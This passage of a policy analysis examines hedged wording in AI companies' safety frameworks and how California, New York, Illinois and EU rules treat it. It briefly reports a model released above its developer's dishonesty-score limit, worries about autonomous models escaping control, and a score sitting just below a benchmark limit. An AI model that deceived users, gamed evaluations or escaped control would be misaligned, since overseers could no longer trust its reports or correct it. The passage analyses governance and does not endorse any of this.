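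If that is right, Google had to run new evaluations, and it may have done so. The clause the Midas Project quoted requires Google to run evaluations but not to publish them. "Additional safety evaluations" could mean a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities or a routine check that the model refuses harmful requests. Google could settle most of the dispute by naming the underlying model and listing the tests it ran before February 12. Mowshowitz objected less to a particular breach than to Google releasing the update with no discussion of safety at all, which he called "rather unacceptable."

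### xAI's missing model card and published score

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a model card. Outsiders could see that the document was missing, and researchers at competing companies publicly criticised the omission. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results. It released a model card in August.

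At the Seoul summit, xAI had promised to be open about how it carried out its safety commitments, and releasing a leading model with no published test results is hard to reconcile with that promise. But the Seoul text does not mention model cards or set a deadline for each release, so xAI could claim that publishing one six weeks after the release was enough. It could not have claimed this if it had promised to publish a model card on the day of release.

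Later that summer, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 even though the model scored above xAI's own 50% limit on dishonesty. xAI argued that the score mattered less for a coding model. Gallagher disagrees, because a model that acts on its own may pose a greater risk of escaping control. There was much less to argue about in this case because the limit itself was clear, and the dispute was only over whether xAI had a good reason to exceed it. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just below the limit.

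### The White House commitments

These disputes arose because somebody noticed a particular release. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) instead assesses sixteen companies against eight commitments they had agreed to, which the White House first announced in 2023, before most of the companies had safety frameworks. The commitments included testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks, labelling AI-generated content and protecting model weights from theft. The researchers scored each company's public disclosures using a detailed rubric for each commitment.

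OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over 50%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent security could receive one. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some security details from thieves, but they could still publish the result of an outside audit, which would be more informative to the public than to an attacker. Information sharing is also hard to check, because a company may brief a government or a competitor in private. The scores therefore measure a mix of compliance and openness, and a low score is weak evidence that a company broke its commitments.

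Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promise in their frameworks, and the best score for security was much higher than the best score for safeguards against misuse. It seems that companies can make fairly specific promises about security while outsiders have little evidence about whether they keep them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

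### Who could settle the disputes

The table shows what outsiders had to work with in each dispute and what they would still need to settle it.

| Dispute | Wording | Public evidence | Still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Contested, but the critics' reading fits better | OpenAI described its monitoring and its limits | Someone to rule on the meaning |
| OpenAI, Critical rating in July 2026 | "Novel" and "all severity levels" undefined | A partial account of the breach | Definitions and technical details |
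| Google, Deep Think | "Meaningful" and "material" undefined | Test scores, but no list of safety evaluations | The model's identity and the evaluations |
| xAI, Grok 4 | No named document or deadline | Anyone could see that the card was missing | A more specific promise |
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 | A numerical limit | xAI published the score | Nothing |
| White House, protecting model weights | General | Almost none at most companies | Outside audits |

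More disclosure would help most with Google's case and the White House commitments, but it would do little to settle the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, where the two sides still disagree even though the main facts are public. OpenAI's framework gives the Safety Advisory Group the final say when it is unclear whether a model is covered, but doesn't appoint anyone to decide what an unclear requirement means. In practice OpenAI decides, and it had a new product waiting to be released. Gallagher points out that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model's release.

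A court could later decide what the disputed wording means. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In contract disputes, courts often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, because that party could have been clearer. A framework is not a contract with the public, but the same reasoning would count against OpenAI. The company had ten months to notice the problem, and it announced its intended meaning in the same document that announced a model exempt under that meaning.

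OpenAI could reduce the conflict of interest without an outside judge by publishing its interpretations in advance. If it had explained in the autumn of 2025 that the safeguards depended on autonomy, critics could have objected before the interpretation affected any release, and OpenAI would have had more reason to develop a proper test of autonomy. It could also adopt a rule that unclear requirements apply in their stricter sense until it revises the text.

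A drawback of enforcement is that it falls most heavily on companies that make clear promises and report honestly on them. Mowshowitz believes OpenAI broke its framework, but worries that holding it to account also punishes it for having good commitments and for admitting that it had not met them. Google disclosed less, so critics had less evidence to use against it. xAI published both a numerical limit and a score that exceeded it, and later dropped the limit.

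## How laws treat the wording

Until recently, a company that didn't follow its safety framework mainly risked its reputation. California can now seek penalties from large developers that don't comply with their own frameworks. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has a code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply with its AI Act. The three states mostly let companies choose their own wording, so hedged wording may now limit a company's legal liability as well as what it promises the public.

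### What a framework has to contain

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. Its framework rules apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, security, incidents, internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company.

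California's law prescribes the topics a company must address but not what it must promise about them. For example, a company must describe how it approaches "using third parties" to assess risks, but it could arguably comply by writing that it uses them when it sees a need. The law sets no maximum level of risk and doesn't require companies to promise a pause.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers the same ten topics as California's law but requires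 a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. This gives the state a better argument against a framework that consists mostly of "may" and "as appropriate". A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also adopt rules to implement the act, so it could presumably specify how much detail is enough.

Illinois's SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, returns to California's word "approaches" but adds a yearly independent audit. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the framework requirement and audits begin a year later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require such audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors see unredacted documents and report whether the company has "substantially complied" with the framework requirements. Those requirements include complying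 with the company's own framework, so auditors will have to interpret the framework's wording. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires much more specific content. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and describe the safeguards each tier would need. They must also estimate when they will pass the highest tier that any of their models has reached. The code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline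 for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Meta declined to sign because of "legal uncertainties".

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025, for companies that follow the code |
| Content | How the company "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them | Measurable tiers, safeguards, test triggers, forecasts and responsibilities |
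| Review | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly, plus an audit | Every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds for concern |
| After a revision | New text and justification within 30 days, if the change is material | Same | Same | Changelog for every update, and full text to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

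### Hedges in the laws

Legislators use many of the same hedges as the companies. California requires a company to "review and, as appropriate, update" its framework at least once a year, so only the review is compulsory. A company must also send the state summaries of its assessments of internal risks every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the company specifies. New York and Illinois copied this exception but require the state to agree to the schedule.

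The EU code uses "appropriate" dozens of times but defines it as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing risk. A regulator could argue that a safeguard was inappropriate because it didn't work well enough. Under an undefined "as appropriate", like the one xAI added to its safeguards in June 2026, a company could also argue that a safeguard wasn't appropriate because it was too expensive or inconvenient. But the definition applies only to the code, so a company can still use the word more loosely in its own framework.

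California also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, unless the company made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. This exception protects honest mistakes, which is sensible when the science is so uncertain. But it means that showing a statement was false will often not be enough to prove a violation.

### What the laws require after a revision

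The three states require a justification only for a "material modification". DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, points out that California doesn't define the term. Zhu adds that the statute applies the term to the framework as a whole, so a company could argue that changing one commitment isn't material. Removing a promise to pause would be material on almost any view, but lengthening the interval between reviews might or might not be.

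A justification explains why a framework changed, but it may not list the changes. A company that weakened six commitments could publish the new text with a paragraph about advances in testing and leave readers to find the six changes themselves. California does not require the company to keep the old version online, and Anthropic has withdrawn three versions of the framework it wrote for this law. Zhu argues that laws should require companies to list each change.

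The EU code comes closer to requiring an entry for every commitment, because signatories must describe "how and why" they updated the framework, but it doesn't clearly require one. The AI Office receives the full framework, while companies publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from it.

### If a framework says the company "may" pause

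SB 53 penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Suppose a large developer's framework says it "may pause" development when a model crosses a threshold and the company lacks adequate safeguards. If both conditions are met and the company continues development, has it broken the law?

A company whose framework says it "may" pause probably doesn't violate SB 53's requirement to follow that framework if it chooses not to pause. "May" normally gives permission, so either choice is consistent with the framework. California tells courts to interpret SB 53 liberally "to effectuate its purposes", but that instruction applies to the statute, not to the company's text. The legislature also stated that it intended to increase transparency, and a company that openly keeps its options open has been fairly transparent. If a court read "may" as "must", it would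 impose a duty that the company had publicly declined.

The exact wording changes what the attorney general, the only official who can sue for these penalties, would have to prove:

| Wording in the framework | What would show a failure to comply |
|---|---|
| "We will pause if safeguards are inadequate" | The safeguards were inadequate and the company continued |
| "We will pause if we determine that safeguards are inadequate" | The company reached that conclusion and continued |
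| "We will consider pausing" | Nobody seriously considered it |
| "We may pause" | Probably nothing, unless another sentence required the pause |

The state would have a better argument if, for example, executives had privately ruled out any pause. The statement that the company "may pause" could then be materially misleading, and the good-faith exception would be hard for the company to use. The state would need internal evidence to prove this. SB 53 makes such evidence easier to get by protecting employees who work on serious safety incidents if they report violations to the attorney general.

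The state could also argue that a framework full of options doesn't describe how the company applies safeguards, and so isn't the document the law requires. This argument seems weak in California, where the company only has to describe its approach, and stronger in New York, where it must give details.

The word "may" would be less useful to the company in Europe, because signatories to the code promise to proceed with a model "only" if they have determined that its risks are acceptable, whatever verb they use in their own frameworks. The company still writes and applies the criteria. Breaking the code does not automatically lead to a fine, because the fines are for breaches of the AI Act. But a signatory that ignored the code would lose its simplest way of showing that it complies with the act.

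Even a company that wrote "will" might avoid its commitment by amending it. Suppose it promises to pause, amends the promise internally on June 1, continues training on June 2, and publishes the new text with a justification on June 30. SB 53 doesn't specify which version applied on June 2. The state could argue that the published promise applied until the company published a replacement, since the law requires the company to publish the same framework it complies with. The company could answer that it published within the 30 days the law allows. The state's reading seems better, because otherwise a company could excuse almost any departure with an unpublished amendment. Legislators could settle the question by specifying that a revision takes effect only once the company publishes it.

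### OpenAI's two frameworks

A company can also limit its liability by keeping its strongest promises out of the document it designates for legal compliance. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework, published on May 28, 2026, as its framework under California's law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. It says the document is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" and uses the Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach, including practices that go beyond those requirements.

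| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage |
| Release | Models with High capability "must have" sufficient safeguards | A model with unacceptable risk "is not deployed" without further safeguards |
| Most dangerous cyber models | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No promise to halt |
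| Security | "We will require" listed practices for models with High capability | Present-tense descriptions of measures, but access grants "may be monitored and logged" |

OpenAI's compliance framework covers smaller harms than its voluntary one, and its rule about release is about as firm. The biggest difference is that OpenAI promises to halt development of a model that reaches the voluntary framework's Critical threshold, but not one that reaches the compliance framework's top cyber tier, which it describes in almost the same words. OpenAI does write that a model "may be approved for continued development" if the remaining risk is acceptable. A reader could infer that OpenAI won't approve further development if the risk is unacceptable, but OpenAI never states this.

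Whether California could penalise OpenAI for breaking the halt promise depends partly on which document counts as its framework under SB 53. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description. OpenAI also writes that the Preparedness Framework and its compliance framework "together describe OpenAI's practices", and the compliance framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of deployment governance. But the law requires each company to publish "a" framework, and a court could reasonably accept OpenAI's choice of the compliance framework. Even so, the ban on misleading statements covers anything a company states about how it manages catastrophic risk, so the voluntary Preparedness Framework can still have legal consequences.

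OpenAI's compliance framework is also weaker in places than the code it summarises. Under the EU code, signatories "will continuously" assess risks, partly through quick tests at suitable points. OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run such tests. The unpublished framework may well be firmer, which the AI Office can check but the public can't. OpenAI uses stronger wording when it promises to "draft and implement a remediation plan" if it finds that it hasn't followed its framework, though this promise covers only its obligations under the EU code.

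### Anthropic's two frameworks

In its compliance framework, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update. Zhu finds that this promise follows California's wording almost exactly. Under Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, readers see a change by the date it takes effect but aren't guaranteed an explanation. Anthropic could easily promise, for both documents, to publish changes by the date they take effect and to explain them.

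### Whether companies write less because of the laws

If a company can face a penalty for breaking a promise but not for leaving it out, its lawyers have a reason to recommend promising less. Microsoft's revised framework is probably the clearest sign that this happens. Microsoft moved its discussions of the framework from every six months to every twelve, and attributed the change to aligning with "regulatory obligations". California and the EU code both set a twelve-month interval, but both allow more frequent discussions. Microsoft may simply have wanted a single yearly review for every jurisdiction, but the change still replaced a stricter voluntary promise with a legal minimum.

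Another example may be xAI's June 2026 revision, which replaced numerical limits with a review of "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" and a safety margin. OpenAI's compliance framework had used the same phrase a month earlier. Risk tiers and safety margins are both terms from the EU code, so the two companies may have been adapting their texts to the same rules. The code doesn't require companies to drop numerical limits, and it calls for measurable tiers, but it also accepts purely qualitative estimates of risk, such as "moderate".

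Other evidence suggests the laws lead companies to write more. OpenAI's compliance framework covers harmful manipulation and has tiers for loss of control, two of the risks the EU code addresses, though OpenAI calls much of this work exploratory. Anthropic dropped its plan for security audits from its voluntary policy but has a counterpart in its compliance framework, where a penalty is more likely to apply. Meta and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks in April 2026, after SB 53 took effect, and neither revision consisted mostly of changes that weakened the framework.

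Companies were also loosening their frameworks before any of these laws applied. OpenAI weakened most of the commitments it changed in April 2025, when SB 53 was still a bill. The laws can't explain that revision, so they shouldn't be blamed for all the vague wording since. They seem to have made frameworks broader, and they have probably made some companies more careful about promising more than the law requires.

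The penalties are small, which makes a strong effect less likely. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York's amendments to the RAISE Act cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For the smallest company that SB 53's framework rules cover, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Few companies would rewrite a framework just to avoid a fine of that size, though they might do so to avoid a public finding that they had broken their commitments.

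European fines are far larger. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum at the higher of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. A signatory can't avoid the risk of a fine just by writing a shorter framework, because leaving out required content would also break the code.

### Enforcement so far

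The EU gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, a year after the obligations began. It can demand documents, test models, require safeguards and have a model withdrawn. But in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical dialogues with companies "a first tool of choice" and writes that it may use its powers when these are not enough. The AI Office had already been holding such dialogues for a year. The dialogues may improve companies' practices, but outsiders will learn little about what a disputed word means if the two sides settle its meaning in private. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a confidential tool that lets people who work with AI companies report violations.

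In California, the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex directly concerned liability for a company's own wording, but the state has not confirmed an investigation. California did sue OpenAI on November 16, 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court could decide that allegation without interpreting either of OpenAI's frameworks, since safeguards can be inadequate whatever the company promised. The case would test liability for a company's own wording only if the state also argued that OpenAI failed to comply with its framework. The court might then have to decide which of the two frameworks applies.

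## Whether flexible wording is justified and what it shows about intent

### Rules and standards

Lawmakers also have to decide how much to settle in advance. A speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour is a rule, because drivers know what it requires before they set off, whereas a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides what was reasonable only after somebody has driven. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow defines the two by this difference in timing and asks when each is cheaper.

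Rules usually take longer to write than standards, because the author has to work out answers for situations that may never arise. Standards take longer to use, because people have to interpret them before acting and a judge has to interpret them again afterwards. A rule is therefore more worthwhile when the same question will come up often. Suppose a rule takes 100 hours to write and one hour to apply to each case, while a standard takes 10 hours to write and 10 hours to apply. After five cases, the rule has taken 105 hours and the standard 60. The totals are equal after ten cases, and after fifty the rule has taken 150 hours and the standard 510.

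By this reasoning, a standard suits many capability thresholds. A company may assess only a few new models a year, and it may have to replace an exact test after only a few uses, as Anthropic found when its models began to pass most of its quick biology tests. A rule is better for settling who makes a decision or when the company reports it. Such rules are easy to write, apply to every release and don't go out of date when models improve.

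Kaplow also separates timing from the level of detail. A rule can be simple, like xAI's 50% limit on dishonesty, or detailed, like Anthropic's definition of doubled progress. Critics complained that xAI's limit was a weak indicator of whether a model was dangerous. Their objection was partly to its reliance on one simple number. xAI could have answered with a more detailed rule, such as separate limits on several tests, instead of switching to a judgment of what is "acceptable".

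### Who decides what the text leaves open

A standard such as "reasonable speed" normally depends on an independent judge. Drivers must guess what a court would think, which gives even impatient ones a reason to slow down. Courts also publish decisions, so later drivers know more about what "reasonable" means. With a safety framework, the company that writes "sufficient" or "acceptable" usually also decides whether it has met the standard. It doesn't have to guess what anyone else would decide, and it can interpret the word differently next time.

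More exact drafting would only partly solve this problem. *What is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016), an explainer from the Australian university UNSW, describes the theory of incomplete contracts, which the economist Oliver Hart helped to develop. Nobody can write a contract that anticipates every relevant situation, so it matters who has the right to decide in situations the contract doesn't cover. Economists call this a residual control right. Hart, in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, argues that there is "an optimal allocation" of these rights, as there is of any other good. It is sometimes more efficient for one owner to hold them all and sometimes for several owners to share them.

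Like a contract, a framework leaves some cases uncovered, and at present the company decides nearly all of them. Even if critics got much more exact wording, the company would still decide whatever that wording did not cover. Giving others a share in those decisions would address this more directly. The company's claim to decide alone is weakest on how much risk the public should bear. Even the Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the developers, writes that settling acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit "requires inclusive public discourse".

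### The case for flexible wording

The Forum begins its defence of flexibility by contrasting AI with older dangerous technologies. A general-purpose model has far more uses than a framework could list, unlike a nuclear power station, whose use is clearly defined. The knowledge of biology that helps a model find new drugs may also help someone make a weapon, so a company can't forbid the dangerous capability without losing the useful one. Frameworks also have to deal with deliberate misuse, whereas aviation safety rules deal mostly with accidents. The Forum concludes that companies need to add and amend the risks in their frameworks as they learn.

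Exact targets can also make behaviour worse. UNSW describes a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about employees whose bosses can observe only some of their work. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend less time encouraging creativity, which is hard to measure. A company with a numerical limit on one benchmark has a reason to train its models for that benchmark, so the score can become less informative once the company has to meet the limit. Grok 4.1 Thinking's score just under xAI's limit on dishonesty illustrates this concern, though it doesn't show that xAI trained the model for the benchmark.

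Some critics accept part of this argument. In *Scaling AI Safely*, written when the first frameworks were less than a year old, the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, warned that developers might "check the boxes" instead of using their judgment. It thought the frameworks did more good than harm and wanted them to leave some room for judgment. But it pointed out that safeguards are costly, so a company that doesn't care about the spirit of its policy has an incentive to exploit a phrase like "substantial increase".

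The Federation also concluded, unlike the companies, that scientific uncertainty is a reason for developers to err on the side of caution. This seems to be the best reply to the companies. Uncertainty is a good reason to leave a question open, but it doesn't settle what a company should do in the meantime, since a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could either release it or hold it back.

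Stelling and colleagues suggest that current frameworks may work better as tools for improving a company's own risk management than for holding it to account. Loose wording does little harm in an internal working document, because staff can ask one another what it means. It is harder to defend when the company also wants regulators and the public to rely on the document.

### Three explanations of hedging

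A company might hedge because the science is immature, because its lawyers are cautious, or because it wants credit for a promise without being bound by it. If the reason is immature science, hedges would appear where methods are new, and wording would be firmer where methods are well established. If the reason is legal caution, hedges would appear wherever a broken promise could lead to liability, in announcements as well as frameworks. If the company wants credit without being bound, its language would be firm in announcements and weak wherever keeping a promise would be burdensome.

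The table compares these predictions with six findings. A dash means that the explanation makes no clear prediction.

| Finding | Scientific uncertainty | Legal caution | Positioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance wording is weak although good practice exists | Poor fit | Good fit | Good fit |
| Security wording is firmer than misuse wording | Good fit | Poor fit | Partial fit |
| Companies announce weakenings less fully than strengthenings | – | Partial fit | Partial fit |
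| They announce changes to governance less fully than changes to what follows a bad result | – | – | Poor fit |
| Weakenings did not become more common after California's law took effect | – | Poor fit | – |
| OpenAI's halt promise is missing from its compliance framework | Poor fit | Good fit | Good fit |

A company that copied the best governance wording in the industry would score 75% on Stelling and colleagues' criteria, but the median company scores 20%. For risk analysis, the figures are 28% and 17%. These results suggest that companies may not yet know how to analyse these risks well, whereas in governance they have failed to adopt practices that banks, airlines and nuclear operators have used for years. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and nine scored zero on having an executive risk officer.

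Legal caution might explain why a company doesn't name an auditor, because an audit creates a record of failures. Positioning might also explain it, because independent oversight limits what executives can do, but immature science can't. A more innocent explanation is that some companies left existing arrangements out of their frameworks. Microsoft and Amazon may have done this, since both have long-established corporate governance but scored only 24% and 22%.

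The best score for security is higher than the best score for misuse safeguards. This gap is the clearest evidence that flexible wording reflects scientific uncertainty, since cybersecurity is a much older field. Legal caution explains the gap poorly, because a detailed security promise is easier to prove broken than a vague one. Amazon got the top security score by describing its infrastructure over nearly three pages, including the encryption standards and its own key management service.

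But Amazon also sells that infrastructure to cloud customers, so the company gave up little by describing it. Good security protects a developer's own property, while safeguards against misuse can make its product refuse requests from paying customers. Positioning could therefore produce the same gap. The best way to tell the two explanations apart would be to look at measures that are well understood but expensive. Security against state attackers is a poor test because it is both expensive and technically very hard.

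Companies' announcements described loosened commitments less fully than improvements. Uncertain science may explain why companies loosened the commitments, but it doesn't explain this difference. Positioning explains it better, though Zhu found that companies left out the two kinds of change entirely at almost the same rate. A cautious lawyer might also prefer not to put in writing that a protection had weakened.

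Zhu found that companies did not fully announce 53% of changes to what they must do after a bad test result, such as stopping a release, compared with 78% of changes to governance. If companies were mainly hiding costly changes, they should have been least open about the first kind. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the figures mix weakenings with strengthenings and Zhu draws no conclusion from differences between categories. Changes to a pause promise may also be too conspicuous to leave out.

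Google DeepMind uses "ensure" on its website but the weaker "aims to" in its framework, which fits positioning better than concern about liability. A lawyer worried about liability would probably have softened both, since California's ban on misleading statements also applies outside frameworks. Still, a difference of one word may only show that different people wrote the two texts.

**Liability.** New laws do not appear to be the main cause of hedging. If they were, weakenings should have become more common after California's law took effect, but according to Zhu, their share of the changes to existing commitments fell from 78% to 72%. However, companies may have prepared for the law in advance, and people could already sue over broken promises. The risk of such lawsuits may explain why xAI withdrew its promise to notify the police immediately in an emergency, since a victim could have cited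 the promise in court.

OpenAI's two frameworks provide a better test because they come from the same company and cover similar dangers, but only the voluntary one contains the halt promise. Uncertainty about how to measure the danger would affect both documents, so it doesn't explain the difference well. Legal caution does, but so does public positioning, since OpenAI gets credit for the promise while keeping it in the document where breaking it is less likely to bring a penalty.

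### What wording can show about intent

Scientific uncertainty seems to explain much of the loose wording about thresholds and misuse safeguards, but very little of the loose wording about governance. A company can have several motives at once. A scientist may ask for "substantially" because nobody has a good measure, a lawyer may add "as appropriate", and an executive may welcome the discretion this wording allows.

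Hedges differ in whether better science would let the company remove them. Better tests might let OpenAI define when it has "sufficiently minimized" a risk, but they would not help Google DeepMind name the body it calls the "appropriate governance function". Hedges that better science would not remove are stronger evidence that a company wants discretion for its own sake, though it could want discretion without planning to abuse it. To show bad intent, critics would need something like internal messages in which staff admit that they never expected to keep a promise.

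How companies act when a promise becomes hard to keep is better evidence of intent than wording, and that evidence is mixed. The Federation of American Scientists listed Anthropic's original promise to pause among the "costly signals" that developers were serious. Anthropic later withdrew the promise before it had to pause, which suggests that the promise had been less of a commitment than it seemed. But OpenAI stopped work on Astra, and Anthropic delayed training its next model when its policy probably didn't require it to. A company that wanted only good publicity would have had little reason to do either without strong outside pressure.

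### Drafting between a rule and a standard

Companies can set a firm default and publish their reasons for any departure, instead of choosing between an arbitrary number and "as appropriate". A company could write, "We will not release a model above this limit unless we publish our reasons at least a week beforehand." Outsiders could check whether the company had published its reasons without having to agree with them. Anthropic's comply-or-explain rule for the safeguards in its Risk Reports works similarly, though the company may report deviations afterwards.

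The main weakness of this approach is that a company could publish the same thin excuse every time. The company could guard against this by listing the questions it must answer when it gives its reasons, and by requiring approval from the board or another body that doesn't run the product.

A company can leave a standard open in its framework but define it before each decision. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to "pre-specify empirical evidence" that would show a released system was within the accepted range of risk. OpenAI also sets a pass mark for each safeguard before assessing it, but records the mark in an internal report. If it published the mark before running the tests, outsiders could see whether it had lowered the mark after a bad result. OpenAI could give any pass marks that might help attackers to an outside auditor instead of publishing them.

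A concrete example can make a vague word more precise. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement is a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generational improvement. People could still disagree about what counts as one, but there is much less room for disagreement than with "substantially accelerating".

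**Combining a date with an event.** Naver, a South Korean internet company, once aimed to test its systems every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. The three-month interval guarded against indefinite delay, and the performance condition guarded against sudden progress. According to Zhu, Naver has since replaced this schedule with assessments before launch and evaluations afterwards, using separate criteria for context, use and impact.

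Much of a framework can consist of rules even when the science is uncertain. For example, G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, lists the four roles on its governance board, including its head of technology risk and its general counsel. It also promises yearly external audits and a report on its capability tests at least every six months. The board still has to judge whether a model is safe, but outsiders know who is responsible and when to expect an audit.

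G42 scored 90% for both its risk committee and its external audits. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, had helped write G42's framework, and this may have made it easier for G42 to score well. The study found that companies outside the five leading developers had the best wording on 24 of its 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues note that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. But G42's promises about audits and named roles don't depend on how capable its models are, so OpenAI or Google DeepMind could adopt them without waiting for better science.
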